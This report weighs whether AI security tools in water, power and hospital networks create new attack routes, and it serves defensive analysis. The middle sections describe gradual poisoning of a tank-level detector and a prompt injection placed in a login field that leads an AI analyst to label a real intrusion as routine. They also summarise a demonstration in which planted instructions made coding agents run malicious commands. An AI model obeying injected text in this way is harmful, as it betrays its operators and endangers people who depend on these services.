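# Whether AI defences in critical infrastructure create new ways to attack it

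## How AI is used to defend power, water and hospital networks

Governments class power grids, water utilities and hospitals as critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure soon endangers health, safety or the economy. These services all run on computers, and intrusions are becoming more common. In a 2026 survey of nearly 700 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research body, 34% reported at least one incident in their organisation's industrial systems over the past year, up from 22% the year before (Muncaster, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026).

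Operators have responded partly with artificial intelligence (AI). Some tools learn how a plant normally operates and raise an alarm when it deviates. Others sort alerts, summarise logs for a security team or, in a few places, take action themselves. All of these tools rely on incoming data, some of which an attacker may be able to manipulate. Security agencies, vendors and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing where the data comes from and who can alter it before it reaches the tool.

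### From a water tank to the business network

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual arrangement of these systems in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A reading from a water tank passes through most of the parts it describes.

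A sensor in a water tank measures the level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls equipment. The PLC compares the value with a set point, the level operators want, and starts or stops the pump that fills the tank. This control loop repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. No person approves the individual steps, so if the sensor wrongly reports that the tank is nearly empty, the pump still runs.

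The reading goes from the PLC to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers data from many sites into one control centre. Its server polls the field controllers at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and can send them new set points. An operator watches the level on a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen showing a diagram of the plant. A database called the historian stores the reading. A copy often goes to the business network so that managers can see what the plant is producing.

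Electricity grids follow the same pattern over much longer distances, but a protective relay in a substation has its own programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Some protection should therefore keep working even when the supervisory system is down.

Older OT had its own hardware and protocols and little connection to other systems. Operators have since adopted Ethernet, standard operating systems and remote access, so OT is now far less isolated. An intruder with a stolen office password may now find a route towards the plant. According to Muncaster, theft or misuse of credentials shared by IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident in the SANS survey, at 31% each.

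### Why operators cannot simply patch or switch off

Offices usually fix a software flaw by installing an update and restarting, but both steps are hard in operational technology (OT). Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators must plan an outage days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the operator must each test the update first, because a fault in it could stop the process. Some equipment is so old that the makers of its operating system no longer issue patches. NIST puts the typical life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in IT, and some systems last more than 20.

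Adding security software to old equipment often fails too. A PLC may lack the memory for it, or no anti-malware product may exist for that device, and some vendors withdraw support from customers who install another company's software. In such cases NIST suggests a compensating control, such as a firewall that inspects traffic before it reaches the PLC. Much of the defensive AI in plants also runs outside the equipment, on copies of the data, because operators cannot install it inside.

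Running the plant by hand is a limited fallback. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners in the SANS survey said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. A defensive tool that disconnects a controller on a false alarm could therefore cause an outage.

### How a hospital network differs

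Hospitals have ordinary OT, such as the building automation that runs ventilation and heating, but their networks differ from those of other infrastructure because they also connect medical devices and clinical systems. Infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners exchange data with electronic health records, laboratory systems and image archives. Clinicians need the health record at the bedside, so losing a server can delay treatment even while every medical device still works. In a water plant, by contrast, the business network mostly receives data from the equipment, and the pumps can run for a while without it. Hospitals also hold patient data, so confidentiality matters more there than it usually does in a pumping station.

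Real networks also seem to be more mixed than diagrams of separate layers suggest. Forescout, a network-security vendor, analysed 47,700 network segments (sections that an operator can wall off from one another) at 209 organisations. Of the segments that contained operational technology (OT), 13% held only OT, and of those that contained medical devices, 6% held only medical devices, according to a Japanese report on the study, *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* (三村, 2026). *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes both kinds of device as often sharing segments with other enterprise equipment. Another vendor, Claroty, found game consoles, streaming sticks and Teslas on hospital and industrial networks, according to *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026). Both companies sell products that find such devices, so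 they have an interest in the problem looking large. Still, a camera or games console on a real network may be able to reach a controller directly, even where engineers intended to keep them in separate layers.

### Four kinds of defensive AI

Engineers commonly number the layers from 0 to 5, using the Purdue model. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from the US and six other countries, used the model to show where AI fits in OT. The table below condenses the examples in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Those examples cover running a plant as well as defending it, so the last column adds the defensive tools that would fit each layer.

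| Purdue level | What is there | AI uses in the joint guidance | Defensive tools that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supply data for training models or spotting deviations | None runs here, but detectors depend on this data |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state | Anomaly detectors |
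| 2: local supervision | SCADA, HMIs | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators | Anomaly detectors, network classifiers |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production-management systems | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators | Anomaly detectors, network classifiers |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Threat detection on combined OT and IT data; language models and agents for workflow | Malware and network classifiers, AI analysts, defensive agents |

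Predictive models that work on numbers are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which work on text, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data the operator has exported from the plant.

An *anomaly detector* learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when observations depart from it. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, study a popular design for process data. The detector sits near the SCADA system and the historian and receives the sensor values and actuator states that the PLC observes. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on normal operation it reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. At each time step *k* the detector compares every observed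 signal *y* with its reconstruction *ŷ* and keeps the largest gap:

r_k = max over all signals i of |ŷ_k,i − y_k,i|

It raises an alarm at time *t* only if every gap in a recent window exceeds the detection threshold τ, which is the same as requiring that

min(r_t−W, …, r_t) > τ

In an invented example, the threshold τ is 0.10 and the window holds three gaps. Gaps of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.25 raise no alarm, because the smallest is below the threshold. If the next gap is 0.28, the window holds 0.30, 0.25 and 0.28, and the alarm sounds because all three exceed the threshold. Under this rule, operators don't get an alarm for every momentary spike, but alarms come after a short delay. In this design the detector can only raise an alarm and cannot control the pump.

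Plants change as pumps wear and demand shifts, so a detector trained on last year's data gradually becomes less accurate. CISA lists this drift among the risks of AI in operational technology. Kravchik and colleagues cite an experiment with two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which drift could make a detector trained on the older data useless. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on fresh data from the running plant. This keeps it accurate, but whatever the sensors report during that period may become part of what the detector treats as normal.

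*Malware and network classifiers* sort files or traffic into harmless and suspect. A malware classifier examines files on office computers, servers or the email gateway and may quarantine those it finds suspect. A network classifier examines packets or summaries of connections that show which machines exchange data, how often and by which protocol. It may block connections on the business network. On the OT side, engineers have good reason to give it a copy of the traffic and let it only raise alerts, since blocking a legitimate command could stop a process. Vendors usually train malware classifiers on samples from many sources, so a water utility that buys one knows little about its training data.

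The third kind, the *AI analyst*, is a language model that reads logs and alerts and classifies, summarises or advises. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's alerts and responds to intrusions, uses it, so it is usually at level 4 or 5. A person still decides what to do. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same answer. Two identical alerts could therefore, at least in principle, get different verdicts.

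A *defensive agent* is an AI analyst that can also act, for example by running commands or isolating a device. The joint guidance mentions autonomous defence of both OT and IT among the functions of the business levels, but an agent running on an office server can still cut off a PLC if it has credentials for the plant firewall. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint says that agents could also tailor protection to OT systems that exist in perhaps a dozen copies worldwide, too few for anyone to develop a security product. Experts Alspach interviewed also wanted OT staff to have a central say in how organisations use AI, because interrupting a physical process has consequences that an IT team may not foresee.

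### How widely operators use them

AI is fairly commonly used for detection but rarely acts autonomously. The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey by Takepoint Research, which Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises. Of the respondents, 33.8% reported using AI for threat detection and alerting in OT, and 31.5% for network monitoring and anomaly detection. Those categories include both detectors on process data and classifiers on network traffic, so it is unclear how many plants have a detector like the one above. The nearest figures for the work of an AI analyst are 24.5% for SOC support and 22.2% for incident response and triage. Only 5.0% had agentic AI in production for an OT security function, and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. 7.9% had deployed AI for more than one OT security function.

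These numbers may well be too high. Nozomi Networks and the other commercial sponsor, BlastWave, sell OT security products. Takepoint Research collected the answers through an anonymous online form that took four to five minutes, and offered participants first access to the results. People with an interest in AI were presumably more likely to fill it in.

SANS (2024) found that 10% of respondents were using AI in their OT security strategies. Muncaster reports that in the 2026 SANS survey, a third were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for staff shortages. The 2026 figure includes plain automation, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. Real-time threat and anomaly detection was the most common investment in 2026, at 42%, and detection also came first in Takepoint's survey. Dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of the incidents in the 2026 SANS survey,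 more than any other method, according to Zorz, though these platforms may not all use machine learning.

Utilities expect more from AI than they have installed so far. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), another vendor survey, 87% of respondents expected AI to improve their cybersecurity, while 41% named cybersecurity concerns as a top obstacle to adopting it. All of these figures describe industrial operators and utilities, so they are a poor guide to hospitals.

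### Four ways to attack a defensive tool

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can feed data to a system, take data from it or change the system itself. Installing a defensive tool adds the tool's inputs, training data and update channel to that surface. An AI agent also adds its permissions, which an attacker may be able to misuse. Security writers distinguish four types of attack on such tools, all of which can affect a water plant.

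*Data poisoning* means corrupting the data a model trains or retrains on, so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants. Kravchik and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls a tank's level sensor and wants the tank to overflow. The attacker plans to report a very low level while the tank is full, so that the PLC keeps pumping. An unpoisoned detector would raise an alarm at that reading, so the attacker first distorts the readings gradually, by amounts too small to trigger an alarm. The detector learns from the distorted readings each time it retrains, and by the day of the attack it classifies the false level as normal.

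In an *evasion* attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and shapes an input so that the model misjudges it. In the same plant, the attacker would choose false readings close enough to the expected values to pass the detector while the real water level climbs. Kravchik and colleagues point to earlier research in which an attacker with only some of the sensors could find it very hard to do serious physical damage and still evade a neural-network detector, presumably because the remaining sensors' readings would conflict with the false ones. They therefore expect attackers to try poisoning.

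In a *prompt injection* attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads as data, and the model follows them. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so the two are hard to keep apart. Suppose the water utility has a login page for engineers who work remotely, and an attacker types an instruction to the AI analyst into the username field. The login fails, but the log records the instruction. When the AI analyst later processes the log, it may follow the instruction and label a real intrusion as routine. The attacker needs no account and no access to the plant.

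Some authors call this last technique "log poisoning", or simply poisoning, although it changes neither the training data nor the model, which would behave normally on a clean log. The name can mislead operators, because retraining on clean data may repair a poisoned detector but does nothing about injected text.

A *supply-chain attack* reaches a target by first compromising a supplier, component, model or update that the target trusts. An attacker might break into the company that makes the water utility's detector and alter the model in the next update, which the utility's own staff then install. The attacker need not tamper with the plant's sensors or logs. This type overlaps with the others because it is defined by the attack's route, and a poisoned model may well arrive by that route. Few operators are well placed to notice such an attack. According to Muncaster, only a fifth of the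 organisations in the SANS survey had a fully functional programme for managing third-party risk.

Apart from attacks through suppliers, how exposed each tool is depends heavily on who can write the data it reads. An attacker generally has to control something in or near the plant to feed false data to a detector that monitors process data. A stranger on the internet can send text to an AI analyst by trying to log in, if the organisation logs failed logins and passes those logs to the model. An agent is exposed in the same way and can do more harm when it errs.

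| Tool | What it reads | Who writes that in normal operation | What an attacker needs in order to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector on process data | Sensor values and actuator states, both live and for retraining | Sensors and PLCs; staff who calibrate sensors or change set points | Control of a sensor, its link to the PLC, or the PLC itself |
| Malware or network classifier | Files and network traffic; for training, the vendor's samples | Anyone who sends the organisation a file or connects to its network | An email or a connection; for training data, a way into the vendor's sample collection |
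| AI analyst | Logs, alerts and files attached to a case | Every user and device whose activity leaves a record, including outsiders who fail to log in | Often no more than an action that the organisation logs |
| Defensive agent | Everything an AI analyst reads, plus the output of its own commands | The same people and devices, plus the machines it investigates | The same as for an AI analyst, or control of one machine that the agent will inspect |

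## The main views on whether defensive AI makes infrastructure safer

No one disputes that outsiders can write some of what a defensive AI tool reads. People disagree about how much harm follows, and whether a utility or hospital would be worse off without the tool. There are roughly four views. Some people think defensive AI gives attackers a dangerous new way in. Others think defenders will lose without it. A group of government agencies accepts AI within strict limits. Many practitioners think old weaknesses, such as controllers exposed to the internet, matter more than the use of AI by either attackers or defenders.

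These groups mean different things by defensive AI. The AI Now Institute, the main critic, writes about agents built on language models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mostly means searching program code for flaws before attackers find them. Agents can do this work, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of tool. The agencies cover every use of machine learning in OT, including maintenance. Hardly anyone argues about anomaly detectors, such as one that watches a water tank, even though detection is the most common security use of AI in plants.

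### Defensive agents as a new way in

The AI Now Institute, which describes itself as an independent research institute working in the public interest, set out its case in July 2026. The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) consists of a technical post by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf and a policy brief called *Friendly Fire*. Milanov and Khlaaf asked agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted open-source code for security problems, and showed that instructions planted in the material could make an agent run malicious commands on its user's machine. From this the AI Now Institute argues in the brief to a much more general conclusion:

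1. Frontier language models cannot distinguish safe instructions from untrusted data. This limitation comes from their architecture, so developers cannot fix it within the model.
2. Defensive work means reading untrusted material.
3. An agent can run commands or reach sensitive systems, so an attacker who controls its instructions also gains those powers.
4. Other safeguards do not close the gap. The existing ones failed in the test, and people who must approve an agent's actions under time pressure tire of the requests or trust the machine too much.
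5. Organisations should therefore not use agentic AI in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

This argument applies to defence in particular because security tools have to read untrusted material. A company can restrict an agent that drafts its invoices to documents its own staff wrote, but a security tool with the same restriction would be almost useless, since the files and log entries most worth examining are those an intruder may have written.

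The brief also gives a more exact test, advising against any agent that takes in untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on. It also advises against such an agent if its output informs security or safety decisions or goes into an automated process that does not clean it. This arguably covers an AI analyst that can only label alerts and can't disconnect a PLC, because the SOC acts on its labels. The advice does not cover an anomaly detector on process data, which reads numbers and takes no instructions that it could confuse with them. The claim that poisoned detectors are a serious danger therefore needs a separate argument.

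The demonstration shows that one kind of attack got past the protections in particular products. It cannot by itself establish that no protection will ever work, so the brief bases that conclusion on its claim about architecture. The brief is more cautious about measures outside the model. It accepts that operators may reduce the attack surface by limiting an agent's autonomy, but says they will struggle to resolve the problem fully. But security teams already manage many risks that they can reduce but not remove. For example, few people think hospitals should do without firewalls, even though firewalls have exploitable flaws.

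The AI Now Institute's argument moves from "not fully fixable" to "do not use", which requires a further premise about the burden of proof. The institute seems to assume that an operator must show a system is safe before switching it on, and that a benefit elsewhere does not excuse a failure to do so. This is the tradition behind the safety and reliability standards that have historically governed technologies such as nuclear systems, and the institute complains in an earlier report on military AI that an arms-race narrative is displacing those standards. Someone who instead compares a hospital's total risk with and without the agent could accept the institute's technical claims and still install one.

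The institute does not sell security products, but it had a policy position before the experiment. In the military report, it had already opposed what it saw as a rushed introduction of untested AI into defence and civilian infrastructure.

### Defenders who cannot keep pace

People who want more AI in defence start from what attackers can do. The White House (2026), in a summary of a meeting it held in March on AI for cyber defence, describes adversaries using automation and AI to scale up attacks that outpace traditional defences. Anthropic (2026) applied similar reasoning to power, water and transport in October, when it launched what it calls the Cyber Mission. Put together, the argument runs like this:

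1. Attackers are gaining access to capable models, and a utility that refuses AI does nothing to stop them.
2. Hostile states have spent years gaining footholds in infrastructure so that they can disrupt it.
3. Defenders have decades of experience but severe shortages of staff and money.
4. AI can find flaws in software very quickly.
5. Defenders should therefore get the strongest models early, and use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

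Much of the urgency comes from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, in *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe's Governance Gap*, the UK AI Security Institute found that it solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. Anthropic gave vetted organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, on what Csernatoni and Pawlak call a "defenders-first rationale". Defenders have a head start only until similar models spread, so on this view waiting a year for perfectly safe tools is also risky.

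The Cyber Mission covers utilities through its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the program will supply models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure, and those companies will then look for flaws in their customers' systems. The eleven founding partners include the OT security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks, the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, and consultancies such as Deloitte. Working through such firms makes sense because a small water utility is unlikely to have staff who could run a frontier model, but it could also leave many operators dependent on models from one developer.

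Anthropic has also gone beyond code. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company said it had offered models and technical support to more than half of US states and to large infrastructure operators, for uses that include incident response. An agent that helps with incident response has to read what an intruder left behind, which is the situation the AI Now Institute warns about.

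The US government has adopted much of the same reasoning. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would expand AI-enabled defensive tools and make security services easier to obtain. The order says that operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should benefit, and should get access to the most capable models "where appropriate".

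The order also told the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to stop different groups from scanning the same software, confirm the flaws they find and decide which to fix first. CDO Magazine identifies the resulting programme as Gold Eagle. Under a separate voluntary framework, the government can see a highly capable model up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners, and can help choose which partners get early access. The White House addressed the subject again in late November in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

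The order rules out mandatory licensing of new models. It also sets no security test that a defensive tool must pass before a rural hospital receives it, although CISA's guidance could add one. The order has an industrial aim as well as a defensive one. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House says it wants the best and safest technology deployed rapidly, and it presents light regulation as a way to keep American AI in the lead.

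Others outside Anthropic and the administration also support this position. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, called using such models in defence "a strategic imperative", according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends incentives for companies to keep developing AI detection tools.

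Anthropic sells access to its models, and its partners sell security services and equipment, so all of them gain if utilities become convinced that they need AI. But Anthropic also writes that Glasswing's partners found many vulnerabilities and that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in the same announcement that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Both statements go somewhat against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes them more notable, though the first also helps to justify a larger programme.

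The weakest step in the argument for defensive AI is the assumption that finding flaws makes infrastructure safer. Sabin reports that Glasswing showed how quickly AI can find vulnerabilities and how hard it still is to verify and fix them. Sabin also reports that Anthropic has not explained how its partners will test repairs without disrupting a utility. An office might fix a flaw within days of finding it, but a plant that must schedule an outage and wait for a vendor's approval can take years. During that time, attackers would have reason to steal the list of unrepaired flaws.

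Some of the new tools also leave their users to check the findings. OSS Scanner, the free service that Anthropic launched for open-source software on the same day, sends reports to the code's maintainers without human review. The reports arrive sooner as a result, and Johnson says some projects had asked for unreviewed findings. But Constantin says that Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000. A maintainer who acts on a wrong report therefore bears most of the cost.

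Giving defenders early access is difficult because a model that finds flaws for a utility can also find them for an intruder. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model more widely. The interim solution was to vet recipients. This favours large, well-known organisations, and the rural hospitals in the president's order are probably among the hardest to reach this way.

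### AI within strict limits

The nine agencies that issued the December 2025 joint guidance neither urge operators to adopt AI nor tell them to avoid it. They come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and include the US National Security Agency and the FBI.

CISA and its partners accept that AI can make infrastructure more efficient and improve decisions, but say it adds complexity and may create new attack surfaces, especially where it opens a path from the internet into the plant. They name prompt injection as a risk specific to AI. Because language models can also make up plausible but false answers, the agencies conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, where safety means preventing physical harm to people or property. They base this rule on reliability, so it would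 apply even in a plant that nobody was attacking.

The agencies also reason that humans remain answerable for physical safety, so a person must be able to understand, overrule and replace whatever the AI does. An operator may therefore use AI where it does the job better than established technology, provided it has passed tests and the plant can carry on safely when the AI fails.

Under the guidance, operators first compare AI with established technology, and they may decide against AI as a result. Its example is a fictional operator that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator must state what would count as success (25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs) and what the system must not do, such as raise frequent false alarms or use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. A water utility considering an anomaly detector could similarly write down which intrusions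 the detector has to catch and how many false alarms a week its operators can investigate. If a fixed rule on the tank level would work as well, the utility has no reason to buy the detector.

For systems that pass, the agencies prefer a "push-based" arrangement, in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. In the water plant, the historian would copy tank readings to an outside server, where a model could examine them but could not reach the PLC. An attacker who tricked the model might get it to give the engineers bad advice, but could not use it to start a pump. This addresses much of the concern about an agent's privileges. It does much less to protect against false data, because a forged tank reading would be sent out along with the genuine ones.

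The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control may offer less protection than it seems to, because few practitioners in the SANS survey said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than two days.

CISA and its partner agencies disagree most sharply with the AI Now Institute about human approval. The agencies say operators bring context and catch errors, while the institute says that operators under pressure will approve whatever the agent proposes. In their guidance, the agencies partly concede this, warning that staff may rely too heavily on AI, lose the skill to run equipment by hand and misread a model's output. They add that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The agencies recommend training, written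 procedures and independent checks, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor or an engineer's inspection in person. An independent sensor seems the most reliable of these because it does not depend on staff staying alert.

The guidance is also in tension with the White House, which spoke in March of "targeted response at machine speed", because an approval step takes that speed away. The tension is limited, though, because the guidance specifically restricts AI's control of OT. An agent that isolates an infected laptop in the billing department within seconds could be compatible with both, but one that cuts off a controller without approval would not be.

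The agencies have nothing to sell, but they thank BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks for contributing to the guidance, and all of these except BP sell security products. Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks are also founding partners in Anthropic's programme. The guidance is voluntary, so an operator with no budget for testing can ignore the limits and install the tool. The text is also a year old, and its judgement on reliability predates Mythos Preview and later models. Better models could weaken that part of the case, but they would not change who is responsible for an accident such as a tank overflow.

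Two American think tanks take positions between those of the agencies and the advocates of rapid adoption. R Street (2025), which favours limited government, describes agents as already valuable to overstretched security teams and proposes voluntary guidelines for each sector to keep agents secure and reliable. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) observes that autonomy and tool use make agents both useful and hard to control, and that many companies and government bodies are delaying adoption as a result. As its title suggests, the institute values security partly because it would allow more agents to be adopted, whereas the nine agencies treat security as a condition that some uses of AI will not meet.

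### Old weaknesses before new tools

Many people who work on industrial security think the argument about AI distracts from the simpler problem of long-standing weaknesses in these systems. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), published in August 2026 during a wave of attacks on US water systems, reported experts' view that AI was reducing the time and expertise hackers need but not fundamentally changing how they break in. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could target it, but that a model can now do much of that work for them. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace said that AI does not erase the problems operators have had for years, including exposed operational technology, difficult patching and systems that nobody can simply switch off.

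None of these experts sets out a full argument, but one can be reconstructed from what they and others say:

1. Attackers get into infrastructure mainly through weaknesses that already exist.
2. AI makes those weaknesses cheaper to exploit but did not create them.
3. Removing a weakness stops an attacker with or without AI, whereas a detector may miss the attack or raise the alarm too late.
4. Operators have little money and few staff, so they cannot do everything at once.
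5. They should therefore disconnect, patch and separate their systems before they spend on defensive AI or worry much about attacks on it.

Testing of Mythos Preview offers some support for the claim that ordinary security work still stops a very capable attacker. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that the model, which completed the 32-step intrusion, struggled against an environment that was both hardened and actively defended. But the test didn't measure hardening without active defence, and stronger models have appeared since.

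Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, takes the idea furthest. It argues for "deliberately limiting the exposure of critical functions to a contested digital environment", whereas most security strategies assume that operators can protect those functions inside it. The laboratory has promoted this approach for more than a decade under names such as Cyber-Informed Engineering. In the water plant, engineers might fit a mechanical float switch that cuts power to the pump when the tank is full. The switch doesn't use data or machine learning, so an attacker with complete control of the level sensor, the PLC and the anomaly detector still could not make the tank overflow by running that pump. The plant could still use a detector, but an attacker who fooled it could do less damage.

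Operators have failed to apply these well-known remedies partly for political reasons. Sabin recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried under President Biden to make water utilities adopt basic security measures, then rescinded the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Axios reported in April that the Trump administration had cut CISA's funding and staff and proposed more cuts, while its nominee to run the agency had waited more than a year for Senate confirmation. The June order gives CISA several new jobs with 30-day deadlines, but the order is subject to the availability of funds.

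Accounting rules may also discourage utilities from spending on cyber defence. Scott Orton, chief executive of the security company Owl Cyber Defense, points out in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* that current rules treat this spending as an operating expense. Regulators control what many utilities charge, so protection against a future attack would mean asking customers to pay more today. Orton wants the Treasury to let utilities count this spending as capital investment, like a new pump, so that they can spread the cost over many years. The change would help utilities pay for AI, but also for firewalls or for separating their networks.

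These sources also have commercial interests, though less obvious ones than Anthropic's. Most of the experts in Sabin's article work for security vendors, and Owl sells hardware that separates networks, which Orton recommends. Idaho National Laboratory is promoting a method that its researchers helped develop.

Even if AI merely speeds things up, it can make existing flaws more dangerous. Suppose a utility has an exposed controller of a rare type, and only a handful of groups in the world have the patience to learn how it works. If a model can learn it in an afternoon, the same flaw becomes far more dangerous. Orton makes a related point about the United States, where people have taken some comfort from the fact that infrastructure has such varied owners and equipment that no single attack would work everywhere. That variety is much less reassuring if a model can study many kinds of equipment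 quickly. Operators may also be unable to remove a flaw quickly, since OT equipment can stay in service for decades. Until they can replace the equipment, monitoring it from outside may be the best they can do, and some of the better monitoring tools use AI.

### Where the views are compatible

Much of this disagreement disappears when the question is about a particular tool. The table applies each argument to four uses of AI. Some entries are inferences, because nobody has published a position on all four.

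| Use of AI | "A new way in" | "Defenders cannot keep pace" | "Strict limits" | "Old weaknesses first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector that only raises alarms | Outside the argument, which concerns language models | In favour | Acceptable if it passes tests and beats simpler tools | Useful, but less urgent than removing exposed devices |
| Agent that searches code for flaws | Against, if the code is untrusted and the agent can run commands | Strongly in favour | No specific advice | Worth only as much as the repairs that follow |
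| AI analyst that sorts alerts for the SOC | Arguably against, because staff act on its output | In favour | Acceptable, preferably on data the plant sends out | A help to small teams, but no substitute for patching |
| Agent that controls plant equipment without approval | Against | No explicit position | Limit it | Cut the connection it would use |

Nobody in the debate explicitly argues for letting a language model run a pump unsupervised, and hardly anyone objects to a detector that watches process data and can only sound an alarm. The serious disagreement is over the two uses in between. The AI Now Institute's advice not to use agents there conflicts directly with Anthropic's programme, and rewording either position would not resolve the conflict.

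Other views are compatible. An operator could accept both that language models confuse data with instructions and that attackers are getting faster, and so use models only where a manipulated one could do little damage. The joint guidance recommends something close to this. The measures that Idaho National Laboratory favours would also help, since a float switch makes a pump safer whether an attacker has hacked a PLC or hijacked an AI agent. Anthropic could agree with nearly all of the argument about old weaknesses, because its programme exists to find and repair them.

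The views are harder to reconcile when money is limited. A large power company can remove its exposed devices, separate its networks and buy AI tools in the same year. A rural water utility with one part-time technician will probably have to choose. Advice to do all three is not much help to that utility, which needs to know which one reduces its risk most. The order and the Cyber Mission are both meant to make the choice easier by bringing in outside help, but Sabin notes that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing.

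### The factual questions that divide them

Some of what separates these positions is a matter of values, such as how much proof of safety a hospital should demand before it installs something. Most of it turns on facts that tests, incident records or field trials could in principle establish:

- How easily can an attacker poison a detector that learns from plant data? If it takes control of the sensors first, does the poisoning give the attacker anything that such control did not already provide?
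- How often do injected instructions succeed against AI analysts and agents with current protections, when the text arrives through ordinary logs and files?
- Do people who review an agent's proposals actually stop the harmful ones, or do they approve nearly everything after the first few weeks?
- If many utilities rely on the same few models and suppliers, could an attacker who compromised one of them reach all of its customers?
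- When a defensive tool fails or an attacker turns it against its owner, do relays, mechanical limits and manual procedures still prevent physical harm?
- Do operators with AI detect intrusions and repair flaws sooner than similar operators without it, or do they mainly accumulate longer lists of problems?
- For a utility that can afford only one improvement, does a defensive AI tool prevent more harm than disconnecting its exposed controllers?

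## Poisoning a detector through the plant data it learns from

Operators retrain anomaly detectors as pumps wear and demand shifts, so anyone who can falsify the new data for long enough gains some influence over what the detector accepts as normal. Researchers have been measuring that influence since about 2020, and their results don't all agree.

### How false readings get into the training data

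Operators can retrain a detector online or offline. With online training, the detector updates at intervals on the data the plant has produced since the last update. Kravchik and colleagues mention an industrial boiler whose feed varies so much that a model predicting the flow through it needs regular retraining. With offline training, engineers export records from the historian, clean them and build a new model. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways bad data can enter offline training without anyone tampering with a sensor. Someone may merge two exports carelessly, fail to label the period of an attack, or alter the historian itself.

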